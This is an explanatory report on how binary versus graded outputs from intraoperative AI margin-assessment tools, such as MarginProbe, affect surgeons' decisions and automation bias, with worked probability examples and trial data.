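# Binary AI outputs and surgeon overreliance in intraoperative decision support

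## Decisions during surgery and the risk of trusting a machine too much

Intraoperative decision support is software or a device that informs a choice during an operation. Some of these tools give a binary output, a result with only two possible values, such as positive or negative. For example, in breast-conserving surgery, a surgeon removes a tumour with a rim of surrounding tissue, leaving as much of the breast as possible. Suppose a device tests the outside of the removed tissue and reports one edge as positive. This means that tumour cells may reach the cut surface and that more may remain in the patient. While the patient is still under anaesthetic, the surgeon can take another slice from the matching wall of the cavity or close the wound.

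Removing too little or too much tissue can harm the patient. The edge of the removed tissue is the surgical margin, and current guidelines count it as positive when tumour cells lie directly at its inked surface. *Re-Excision After Positive Margins in Breast-Conserving Surgery* (2025) reports that 8–10% of operations leave a positive margin, which about doubles the risk of the cancer returning locally. Guidelines then recommend a second operation, which can spoil the cosmetic result, delay drug treatment and add surgical risk. An unnecessary slice removes healthy tissue. Even when a tool correctly flags a suspect spot on the removed tissue, the surgeon can have difficulty finding the matching place in the cavity. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentions this difficulty in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2024) for Lumicell, an imaging system that scans the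 cavity instead.

### What surgeons decide, and on what evidence

Whether to extend a resection margin is one of hundreds of decisions a surgeon makes in an operating day. Rodriguez-Reyes, Salem-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon*, propose classifying these decisions by several criteria, though nobody has yet validated the scheme. They distinguish decisions that must be made in seconds, such as how to respond when a vessel starts to bleed, from those that allow deliberation, such as whether to extend a margin. They suspect that fatigue may impair deliberative decisions more, since these need sustained concentration. They also separate decisions that a surgeon can adjust later from irreversible ones, such as the extent of a resection.

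Much of the difficulty in making decisions during surgery lies in working out what is where. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?* lists 25 challenges, drawn from interviews with surgeons, in keyhole operations to remove part of a kidney. Thirteen concerned spatial navigation, including finding and identifying the target or the structures at risk. Five concerned the detection of lesions or complications, and only three were strategic decisions. An AI tool that labels tissue therefore addresses a problem that surgeons do find hard. Surgeons receive its output while they are already reasoning about the operation. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes intraoperative decision-making as a continuous cycle in which the surgeon starts from a plan, assesses the situation, reconciles new information with old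 and revises the plan. Pausing to think interrupts the operation, but it is also a safety precaution.

Surgeons rely first on sight and touch, but neither detects microscopic tumour reliably, and robotic surgery removes most of the sense of touch. *Margin Matters* (Ivanov, Khalid and Dimov, 2025), a review of margin assessment in the breast, describes a study of 164 women with tumours that surgeons could feel. When surgeons operated by touch, 17% of patients needed a further excision, compared with 6% when they used ultrasound guidance. However, ultrasound depends heavily on the operator's skill. Surgeons can also X-ray the removed tissue, but these X-rays detect only about 55% of positive margins, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Confocal Microscopy for Intraoperative Margin Assessment of Lumpectomies by Surgeons* (2025).

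The best established check during the operation is the frozen section. A pathologist freezes a tissue sample, slices it and examines it under a microscope, which takes about 15 to 20 minutes according to the National Cancer Institute. Freezing can distort fatty tissue, and the pathologist sees only the sampled tissue. Susan G. Komen's *preserving breast tissue samples*, a patient guide from a breast cancer charity, warns that frozen sections can miss cancer or wrongly indicate it, so pathologists always need to confirm the result.

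Confirmation comes from the permanent section, for which laboratory staff soak the tissue in a fixative, usually formalin, embed it in wax, then cut and stain very thin slices. These slices give a better picture than frozen ones, but the full report after breast-conserving surgery usually arrives three to seven days after the operation, according to *Waiting for Results From Surgery* (2022). By then, the only way to act on a positive margin is to operate again. Margin devices are meant to give surgeons a result within the minutes they have to decide. A surgeon who follows a wrong result will not learn of the mistake until the report arrives, after the patient has gone home.

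### How often a positive result is right

For a test with a yes-or-no result, sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. Ivanov and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 91% for frozen sections of breast margins, although the underlying studies varied widely. The table applies those figures to 1,000 hypothetical operations, of which 100 leave tumour at the margin.

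| | Tumour at margin | No tumour at margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 86 | 81 | 167 |
| Test negative | 14 | 819 | 833 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

During surgery, the surgeon sees the test result but doesn't know whether it is correct. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, therefore matters most, and here it is 86 out of 167, or 51%. A surgeon who cut more tissue after every positive result would be doing so needlessly about half the time, even with a fairly good test. Negative results are much safer, since 14 of 833, or about one in 60, are wrong. The meta-analysis that found a sensitivity of 55% for the specimen X-ray also found a specificity of about 85%. With those values, the positive predictive value would fall to 29%.

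These values depend on how common positive margins are before the test. The 8–10% figure is the rate after surgeons' usual checks, so the rate may be higher when a device is used earlier in the operation. Ivanov and colleagues describe a trial of 396 patients in which 36% of those who had no routine extra shavings of the cavity had positive margins. At that rate, about 84% of the same frozen-section test's positive results would be correct, but a binary display would show the same "positive" in both settings.

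### The forms an output can take

An AI system usually computes something more detailed than the result it displays, and its designers choose how much to show. The simplest display is binary, marking tissue as suspicious or not suspicious. MarginProbe, a device that measures the electrical properties of the tissue surface, works this way. It reports a positive result when its score is above a threshold, which its developers fixed in advance by comparing readings with pathology results.

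A graded output is any result with more than two levels. The simplest kind is a category, which pathologists already use when they divide frozen-section margins into positive, close and negative. According to Ivanov and colleagues, one advantage of frozen sections is that they help to measure clearance distances, so surgeons need not rely on "a simple binary result". A score places a case on a numerical scale, such as 7 out of 10, without necessarily giving the likelihood of disease. A probability does give that likelihood, but it is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that tumour should be present in about 30 of every 100 edges to which the system assigns 30%.

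A heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image the model scored highly or relied on. Unlike a single mark for a whole specimen, it shows location, but it may not show how strong the signal is in each region. Lumicell's software, for example, highlights regions of the cavity that it classes as suspicious, which shows the surgeon where to look but does not necessarily grade those regions. Finally, a system can produce a written explanation, which language models now generate easily. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, caution that such models can present incorrect information persuasively.

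Velicki and colleagues also point out that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, cite recent evidence that the way a recommendation is presented can change how much users trust it, and therefore how likely they are to take extra steps to verify it.

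### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Engineers met this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before it reached surgery. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where designers installed automatic controllers because they did the job better than the operators, and then asked the operators to check them. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task", because when a computer weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can, the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

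Something similar can happen in a hospital. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that when no clinician could assess the basis of a recommendation in the time available, a product sold as decision support has in practice become decision substitution. A surgeon using a margin device is in a somewhat better position, because the tissue, the X-ray and perhaps a pathologist are also available. But these checks are imperfect, which is why the device is used.

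"Automation bias" is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves. The term comes from aviation. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces it to Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in a simulated flight. In Mosier's formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the machine's signal instead of looking for themselves.

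Overreliance leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. In the breast operation, the device wrongly marks an edge as positive and the surgeon cuts, despite other evidence that the edge is clear. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the device reports nothing suspicious and the surgeon closes over a firm patch that would otherwise have led them to take another slice.

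Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could use the gauges and map to catch its mistakes.

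Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. On average, they believed the aid's instructions were right only 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors well. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. An aid can improve average performance while causing errors that its users would not have made alone, and those errors do not show up in the average.

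A second experiment, with 144 students, tested possible remedies. Adding a crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students taught about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but just as many omission errors. These were students using a simulator, and surgeons have far more training and far more at stake, but the results are a reason to doubt that a second person or a warning label is enough.

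A similar pattern appears in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while decision support that missed a problem or raised a false alarm increased them by 86.6%.

### Overreliance and its opposite

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

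Disuse can injure patients, just as misuse can. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who has already decided how to interpret the anatomy, dismisses a correct warning from an AI tool and cuts the common bile duct. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that they often arise because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. The table of frozen-section results shows how this can happen. If about half of all positives are wrong, a surgeon may reasonably start to discount even the correct ones.

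The word "overreliance" should apply only when a person follows a wrong output and could have known better. A surgeon who closes after a false negative, with no other sign of tumour, has made an error but has not necessarily relied too much on the device. Alberdi and colleagues also object to words such as "complacency" because they imply blame. People may knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save attention for other work. False prompts can also take up the time a person needs to search properly, which lowers performance even on cases where the computer is right. In their study of computer-aided mammography, effects that looked like overreliance could occur even when people reported distrusting the tool. If they are right, telling surgeons to be more careful will address only some of the causes.

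The format of the output could be one of those causes. A surgeon who sees only a verdict of "positive" cannot tell a reading just over the threshold from one far above it, and so has no guide to which results deserve a second look. Alternatively, people may be drawn towards any advice, whatever its form. Skitka's experiment gives this some support, since the students followed wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. But nobody in that experiment received a graded version of the advice, so it cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of being advised. To do that, researchers would have to give two comparable groups of surgeons the same cases with the same machine errors, show one group verdicts and the other scores, and count how many errors each group caught.

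## What is lost when a score becomes a yes or no

The word "suspicious" on a surgeon's screen is the result of several calculations, each of which discards some information. This is well documented in software that examines digital pathology slides, and devices that scan tissue during an operation can involve similar steps.

### From the image to the word

A scanned slide is usually too large for a computer to process in one piece. *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2024) describes how the software first removes the empty background and then divides the tissue into small patches, often called tiles. A classifier gives each tile a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain disease. The software then combines the tile scores into one score for the slide, compares that score with a threshold and displays the result as a word.

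The simplest way to combine the scores is to keep only the highest. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), which concerns a model for detecting dead tissue, gives the rule as

slide score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)

where s₁ is the score of the first tile and N is the number of tiles. An early system for prostate biopsies, presented in *Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology* (2018), works the same way. Its threshold is usually 0.5, so a single tile above 0.5 makes the whole slide positive. This makes medical sense, since one small deposit of tumour is enough to matter. It also means that developers can train the model knowing only whether each slide contains disease, without marking where.

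Information is first lost when the classifier reduces everything visible in a tile to one number. Two tiles might both score 0.7, one because it contains a faint version of a typical tumour and the other because it contains burnt tissue of a kind absent from the training images. The classifier must return a number between 0 and 1 for every image, and no number in that range means "unfamiliar". Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images, but it helps the surgeon only if the display can show the warning.

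Using the highest tile score as the slide's score discards any disagreement between regions. A slide with one tile at 0.97 and a thousand near zero gets the same score as a slide with 300 tiles at 0.97. The lone tile might be a tiny tumour or a misclassified fold in the tissue, whereas 300 high scores are much harder to explain as an error. The slide score also omits the tile's location, which the surgeon needs in order to know which wall of the cavity to cut.

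If a slide is called positive whenever any tile scores above a threshold, larger samples produce more false alarms. Suppose each healthy tile has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. If the errors were independent, a healthy slide of 1,000 tiles would have a 63% chance of at least one false positive. Errors in neighbouring tiles tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but the same problem affects probes that take several readings on one specimen. Developers counter these false alarms by training on the highest-scoring tile of each slide and pushing that score towards zero when the slide is healthy.

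Using more tiles does not necessarily improve the verdict. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) describes a system in which a second network processed the highest-scoring tiles in sequence. This system did significantly better than simply taking the highest tile score in only one of three cancer datasets, prostate, where the gain was 0.5% on a standard measure of how well scores separate diseased slides from healthy ones. The discarded tiles may therefore matter little to the verdict's accuracy, but they matter more to a surgeon deciding where to cut or whether to believe the verdict.

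Applying a threshold removes any remaining information about how strong the finding was, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "suspicious". The surgeon also cannot tell from that word where the threshold was set.

### How the costs of error set the threshold

Diseased and healthy cases produce overlapping ranges of scores, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A lower threshold catches more disease and causes more false alarms. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) gives figures for a hospital ward alarm that detects patients getting out of bed. Raising the alarm's threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 reduced false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour and sensitivity from 94.1% to 87.0%.

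To reduce both kinds of error at once, developers need a model whose scores separate the two groups better. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants looked for faulty products using one of two alarm systems, each of which produced as many misses as false alarms. One system separated faulty products from sound ones better, so its red cue was correct 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the other. A user could not tell from a red cue alone which system had produced it.

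The best threshold for a decision depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability of tumour, N the harm of a needless cut and M the harm of missing a tumour. Cutting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × N, and leaving the tissue has an expected harm of p × M. The surgeon should therefore cut when

p > N / (N + M)

If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a needless cut, the surgeon should cut whenever the probability of tumour is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The threshold can be higher still when the tissue has an essential function, as in brain surgery near an area that controls speech.

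The manufacturer of a binary device decides in advance how to weigh a missed tumour against a needless cut. If the device's scores are calibrated probabilities, setting the threshold at 0.5 weights the two errors equally, while setting it at 0.2 counts a missed tumour as four times as bad as a needless cut. The same ratio then applies to a patient with little breast tissue to spare and to a patient who could not safely have a second operation. A surgeon who disagrees with the ratio can ignore the device, but can't tell which of its positive results would still be positive at a higher threshold.

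### A worked example

Suppose a device gives calibrated probabilities of tumour and displays "suspicious" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that half the cases it labels suspicious score 0.52 and the other half score 0.98. A surgeon who sees only the word should put the chance of tumour at the average, 0.75.

Now suppose the tissue is valuable enough that the surgeon would cut only when the score is above 0.6. By the formula above, the surgeon then considers a needless cut one and a half times as harmful as a missed tumour. Seeing only the word, the surgeon cuts in both cases, including the 0.52 case, which the surgeon would have left alone after seeing the score. About half of such cases do contain tumour, but the surgeon's own standard requires a higher probability than that.

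The surgeon usually has other evidence too. Suppose the tissue feels soft and looks clear on the X-ray, and this combination is four times as common in healthy tissue as in tumour. The odds of tumour are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of three to one. If the errors in the surgeon's evidence are unrelated to the device's, the surgeon can combine this evidence with the device's result by dividing the odds by four.

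For the score of 0.52, the odds fall from 1.08 to 0.27, a probability of 0.21. For 0.98, they fall from 49 to 12.25, still a probability of 0.92. For the yes-or-no output alone, they fall from 3 to 0.75, a probability of 0.43.

| What the surgeon sees | Chance of tumour | Decision | Chance after the surgeon's own evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.52 | Leave | 0.21 | Leave |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Cut | 0.92 | Cut |
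| "Suspicious" | 0.75 | Cut | 0.43 | Leave |

Given the contrary evidence, a surgeon who sees only the word on the display leaves the tissue in place in both cases, including one with a 92% chance of tumour. That evidence is strong enough to outweigh an average positive result but not a very strong one, and the display does not distinguish the two.

This surgeon reasons perfectly and still makes both mistakes, because the display leaves out the information needed to avoid them. A binary format can therefore cause errors without causing any bias. An observer might mistake the needless cut for overreliance and the missed tumour for stubborn distrust of the AI, and researchers who count only how often surgeons follow wrong verdicts will mix these errors with those caused by bias.

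### Blackwell's theorem

The example illustrates a general result by the statistician David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source of information as at least as informative as another if a decision maker can achieve with it anything achievable with the other, whatever the possible actions and their consequences. A score is at least as informative as a verdict derived from it, because anyone who has the score and knows the threshold can work out the verdict and follow any strategy based on it. An ideal decision maker therefore never does better with the verdict alone than with the score.

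Blackwell also proved that this ranking still holds when the decision maker adds the same independent evidence to both sources. So a surgeon's own findings can't make the verdict more useful than the score if the surgeon combines the evidence correctly.

Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, it can be used to reproduce the other, with random noise added if necessary. Blackwell first proved this for questions with two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed a restriction on the general result. So when a verdict has discarded information, the score would have been strictly better for at least one decision.

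That decision may not be the one the surgeon faces. Nothing is lost if the display threshold equals the surgeon's own threshold for acting and the surgeon has no other evidence. The surgeon would then cut whenever the score was above the threshold and not otherwise, so seeing the number would change nothing. Neither condition held in the worked example. The needless cut happened because the display threshold of 0.5 was lower than the surgeon's threshold of 0.6, and the tumour was missed because the surgeon had other evidence.

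A yes or no also loses little information when few cases fall in the middle of the range. The model behind the bed alarm gave mostly probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a "yes" or "no" from it conveys almost as much as the probability. The most information is lost when a device is often unsure, which is also when the surgeon most needs a warning.

### Scores that mislead

Blackwell's result assumes that the decision maker knows what each signal means. If a score is not calibrated, a surgeon who trusts it may do worse than with a verdict. Suppose that tumour is present in only 70% of cases that score 0.98. After the same four-to-one evidence against tumour, a surgeon who believed the score would calculate a 0.92 chance of tumour and remove the tissue, but the true chance would be 0.37, and the surgeon should leave it.

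The AI system and the surgeon may also make the same mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both flags came from the same misleading shadow on an X-ray, the second would leave the chance at 6.5%.

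Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model the benefit of an AI system mathematically as the value of the new information it provides minus the harm from using that information badly. When the overlap is large, the harm can exceed the value, and people then decide better without the system. Radiologists seem to make this error. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they failed to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, and also gave those predictions too little weight.

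A system that analyses the video the surgeon is watching relies on more of the same information as the surgeon than a margin device that measures electrical properties does, so its agreement with the surgeon is weaker confirmation than it appears. Showing a score instead of a yes or no does not solve this, because neither shows how much the system's information overlaps with the surgeon's.

### How people use verdicts and scores

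Even calibrated numbers can be hard to use. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) cites evidence that people struggle to tell from confidence values when to trust a prediction.

In one experiment, people made better decisions with a yes-or-no verdict than with a score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 loan specialists to approve or refuse loan applications using an AI system that estimated the chance of repayment. The specialists received the same bonus for each correct approval and each correct refusal, so they should have approved a loan whenever the chance of repayment was above 50%. The AI had already used everything in the application, and the specialists' own reading added no useful information. An ideal user would therefore have done equally well with the score or with a verdict set at 50%.

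The specialists were right 74% of the time when they learned only whether the score was above 50, compared with 70% when they saw the score itself and 68% with no AI. An ideal user would have reached 82%. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the improvement to pooling different scores into one answer. A specialist who sees a score of 55 might wrongly refuse the applicant, but a "yes" covers both 55 and 95, which makes the specialist more likely to approve both applicants. When the threshold was 30 or 70 instead of 50, the specialists did about as well as they did with no AI.

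This is good evidence that more detail does not always help real people, but the verdict helped by making them more willing to follow the machine. That was safe in the experiment because the specialists had nothing to add. Surgeons often do have something to add, so a display that discourages them from overruling the machine could also keep them from catching its errors.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked participants to judge whether statements were true and let them search the web for their own evidence before answering. Participants were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's full probability and 68.9% of the time when they saw no probability. With a display of only three levels, they were right 72.5% of the time, so the simpler display preserved essentially all of the benefit. However, each level appeared as a probability (24%,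 57% or 81%), which gives the user much more information than a word such as "suspicious".

The participants were also overconfident in their own judgement. When the AI's probability was below about a third or above about 70%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it may explain why people in both experiments made limited use of the finer detail. Both experiments measured overall accuracy and were not designed to show whether a yes-or-no verdict makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

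Scores could also help by teaching people how sure to be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. All practised with the same AI system, which was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were usually close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the predicted category.

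When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Those who had seen only categories had not improved in this way, nor had those who had seen the numbers that best described the AI. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups. Surgeons may already have firmer habits than these novices.

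Another option is to decide case by case whether to show anything. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a rule that revealed information only when it was likely to improve the decision. On benchmark datasets, the rule did better than showing all the information or none of it. In two user studies, its advantage varied with the task.

### Graded alarms

Decades ago, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, proposed the likelihood alarm as a compromise between a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical score. It has several levels, such as "possible" and "likely", so that operators can save their fastest response for the strongest warnings. The researchers wanted to counter the "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead operators to disregard the system.

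Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants performed a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers and deciding whether they came from a signal or from noise. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The alerts could improve performance on both tasks, and the likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between them. Participants were also able to use the likelihood information in their decisions, and it did not necessarily demand more of their attention. This last finding matters for surgery, where an obvious objection to graded output is that the surgeon has no attention to spare.

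Graded warnings also carry a risk, because people may feel free to ignore a weak one. A pilot who sees "possible" might respond more slowly to a real threat than one who hears a plain alarm. An ideal operator would accept some of these delays in exchange for fewer needless interruptions, but a real one may take low-level warnings less seriously than they should.

The benefit could also depend on which errors the alarm tends to make, so Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) compared likelihood and binary alarms in systems prone to false alarms and in systems prone to misses. There is reason to expect a difference, because grading the warnings helps people sort false alarms from real ones but does nothing for a case that falls below the lowest level and produces no warning. To help with those cases, a margin device would also have to grade its negative results, so that a surgeon about to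 close could distinguish a reading just under the threshold from one near zero.

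## Devices that give surgeons a verdict

Devices present their findings to surgeons in different ways. MarginProbe, which tests the surface of removed breast tissue, gives only positive or negative readings. Claire, a newer device for the same operation, marks suspicious areas on an image that surgeons can also read for themselves. FastGlioma, a research system for brain tumours, gives a score.

### How MarginProbe reaches its verdict

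Once the tumour is out, the surgeon presses a handheld probe against the removed tissue, and a light vacuum holds the two together. A sensor 7 mm across sends a weak radiofrequency signal into the tissue and measures the reflection. Cancerous and normal breast tissue have different electrical properties, so they reflect the signal differently.

According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, the software describes each reflection mainly by the frequency at which the reflected signal is weakest and a measurement of the signal at that frequency. The developers plotted these two numbers for tissue that pathologists had examined and drew a line separating most of the cancerous samples from most of the normal ones. In the operating room, the software checks which side of the line a new reading falls on and gives the surgeon only a positive or negative result.

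The device works best when the tissue under the sensor is mostly one type. In laboratory tests on samples that were at least 75% a single tissue type, it detected all 22 cancerous samples and correctly cleared 87% of the normal ones. Across the full set of 753 readings, which included tumour features as small as 0.15 mm, both rates fell to 70%. The device is least accurate on small deposits, which surgeons most need help finding because they are the hardest to see or feel.

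Under the instructions, the surgeon takes five to eight readings on each of the specimen's six faces. If any reading is positive, the whole face counts as positive and the surgeon should act, usually by cutting another slice from the matching wall of the cavity. The surgeon can't use the probe on that new slice or inside the cavity, so the device can't help the surgeon judge whether the extra cut removed the tumour.

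### How false alarms add up

As with the tiles on a pathology slide, every extra reading on a face is another chance of a false alarm. If each reading on healthy tissue is correctly negative with probability s, and the errors are independent, the chance that n readings are all negative is

sⁿ

The table shows the result for one reading, for six readings on a single face and for 36 readings on a whole specimen.

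| Readings on healthy tissue | All negative if s = 95% | All negative if s = 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% |
| 6 (one face) | 74% | 46% |
| 36 (six faces) | 16% | 1% |

A probe that is right 95% of the time on healthy tissue would therefore give a completely clean result for only about one healthy specimen in six. The 88% column is closer to MarginProbe's performance. In the device's main trial, its specificity for a single face was 46.4%, which is what six independent readings would produce if each had a specificity of 88%.

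The trial found a specificity of 8.9% for whole specimens, higher than the 1% in the table, so false positives must cluster in some patients more than independent errors would. Even so, of the 135 patients in the device group whose specimens were clean on all six faces, only about 12 had no positive reading from the device.

The rule also inflates the device's sensitivity. Suppose tumour lies under one of six spots on a face, and the probe has a 70% chance of detecting it there. If the other five readings each have a specificity of 95%, the chance that the face tests positive is 77%. The extra seven percentage points come from false alarms on healthy spots. In those cases the surgeon cuts a face that does contain tumour, but because of a false alarm, which helps the patient but overstates how well the probe finds tumour.

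The console shows more than the rule uses. *Analysis of the Impact of Intraoperative Margin Assessment* (Rivera, Holmes and Tafra, 2012) includes a picture of a screen that lists a positive or negative result for each of several spots on every face. A surgeon could see that one face had a single positive among eight readings and another had six. Six positives would be harder to explain as chance, but the rule requires the same action for both faces.

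### What the MarginProbe trial found

*A Randomized Prospective Study of Lumpectomy Margin Assessment with Use of MarginProbe* (Schnabel, Boolbol and colleagues, 2014) tested the device in 596 patients whose tumours surgeons could not feel. Surgeons first removed the main specimen, inspected it and cut more where they thought necessary. The researchers then randomly assigned half the patients to MarginProbe and half to usual care. Surgeons in both groups could use X-ray or ultrasound images of the specimen, but not frozen sections. The trial counted a margin as positive if a pathologist later found tumour within 1 mm of the surface, a stricter standard than tumour at the inked surface.

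| | With MarginProbe | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Positive margins missed | 24.8% | 66.1% |
| Clean margins wrongly called positive | 53.6% | 16.6% |
| Patients with a positive margin after the operation | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Patients who had another lumpectomy | 19.8% | 25.8% |

The fall in positive margins is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on repeat operations is weaker. The difference in the table was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many patients in each group initially had positive margins. When the FDA also counted patients who later had a mastectomy, the rates were 23.8% and 28.5%, and the difference was not significant.

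A positive result raised the chance of tumour at the margin only from 19% to 24%, while a negative result lowered it to 11%. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Handheld Radiofrequency Spectroscopy for Intraoperative Assessment of Surgical Margins During Breast-Conserving Surgery*, an insurer's review of the evidence, gives the underlying counts. Of 1,750 faces with a valid reading, 327 had tumour at the margin. The device marked 1,009 faces as positive, and 246 of those had tumour.

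Some of the improvement in detection came from cutting more. Surgeons in the usual-care group found 33.9% of positive margins while wrongly suspecting 16.6% of clean ones. If they had also cut other faces at random until their false-positive rate matched the device's 53.6%, they would have caught about 63% of positive margins. MarginProbe caught 75.2%, so it did add information, but its gain over random cutting was about 12 percentage points, compared with 41 over usual care.

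Surgeons using the device also removed more tissue from walls where the margin was already clean, an average of 21 ml per patient compared with 7.7 ml under usual care. In later operations, surgeons removed more tissue from the usual-care group, so the difference across all operations was only 8.5 ml. Schnabel and colleagues concluded that the device should have little effect on appearance but did not assess appearance directly.

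### Why the trial could not measure surgeons' judgement

The protocol required surgeons to remove more tissue after a positive reading, according to both Schnabel and colleagues and the FDA's summary. The exceptions were walls next to skin or muscle, where there was no more breast tissue to take. Rivera and colleagues report that surgeons could decide how thick the extra slice should be, but not whether to take it.

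Requiring surgeons to cut wherever a face was flagged was a reasonable way to find out what the device could achieve if surgeons followed it. But the results don't distinguish a surgeon who believed the device without question from one who examined a flagged face, felt sure the reading was wrong and cut only because the protocol required it. The 53.6% false-positive rate measures how often the device was wrong about clean margins, but not how often it misled surgeons. The needless cuts can't count as overreliance either, because the surgeons had no choice.

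The FDA reports a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 45.1% for surgeon and device together, compared with 75.2% and 46.4% for the device alone. Surgeons might have raised the combined specificity by overruling some of the false alarms, but the protocol did not allow it.

Surgeons had more freedom after a negative reading, when they could still take another slice if the X-ray or ultrasound looked suspicious. The trial might therefore have shown whether false negatives reassured them into leaving tissue they would otherwise have cut, but the investigators did not record when or why surgeons took each slice. The FDA could not tell whether the benefit came from the readings, the imaging or the extra time surgeons spent examining each face. Surgeons in the device group also had three opportunities to take more tissue, compared with two in the other group.

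An earlier trial of 300 patients in Israel let surgeons choose how to use MarginProbe and whether to act on its readings. The rate of repeat surgery fell by 56%. That trial used a different version of the algorithm, and about 20% of its patients had a pathologist's assessment during the operation, so comparing the two trials can't isolate the effect of letting surgeons decide. To measure judgement, researchers would need to record what each surgeon intended to do before the reading, show the reading, and let the surgeon decide.

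A simpler alternative is to skip the probe and take a slice from every wall. Surgeons in the main trial already took extra slices from all but ten of the 298 patients in the MarginProbe group. At one hospital in an earlier MarginProbe study, surgeons routinely took a slice from every wall, and 28 of 31 patients whose main specimen had a positive margin ended with clean margins, compared with 79 of 163 in the main trial's MarginProbe group. The hospital's surgeons removed more tissue, an average of 113 cm³ compared with 88 cm³, and the patients may have differed in other ways. The FDA judged that MarginProbe's benefits probably outweighed its risks for surgeons who do not routinely take slices from every wall. For those who do, it found too little evidence to decide.

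### The second-generation probe

In September 2025, the FDA approved a new version of MarginProbe with several small sensors and updated software. *MP2—The Next-Generation MarginProbe Device* (2026), a conference abstract, reports results for 706 faces on 119 specimens. With five to 15 readings per face, sensitivity was 76.8% and specificity was 49.1%. When the researchers simulated a limit of five readings per face, sensitivity fell to 74.1% and specificity rose to 58.9%.

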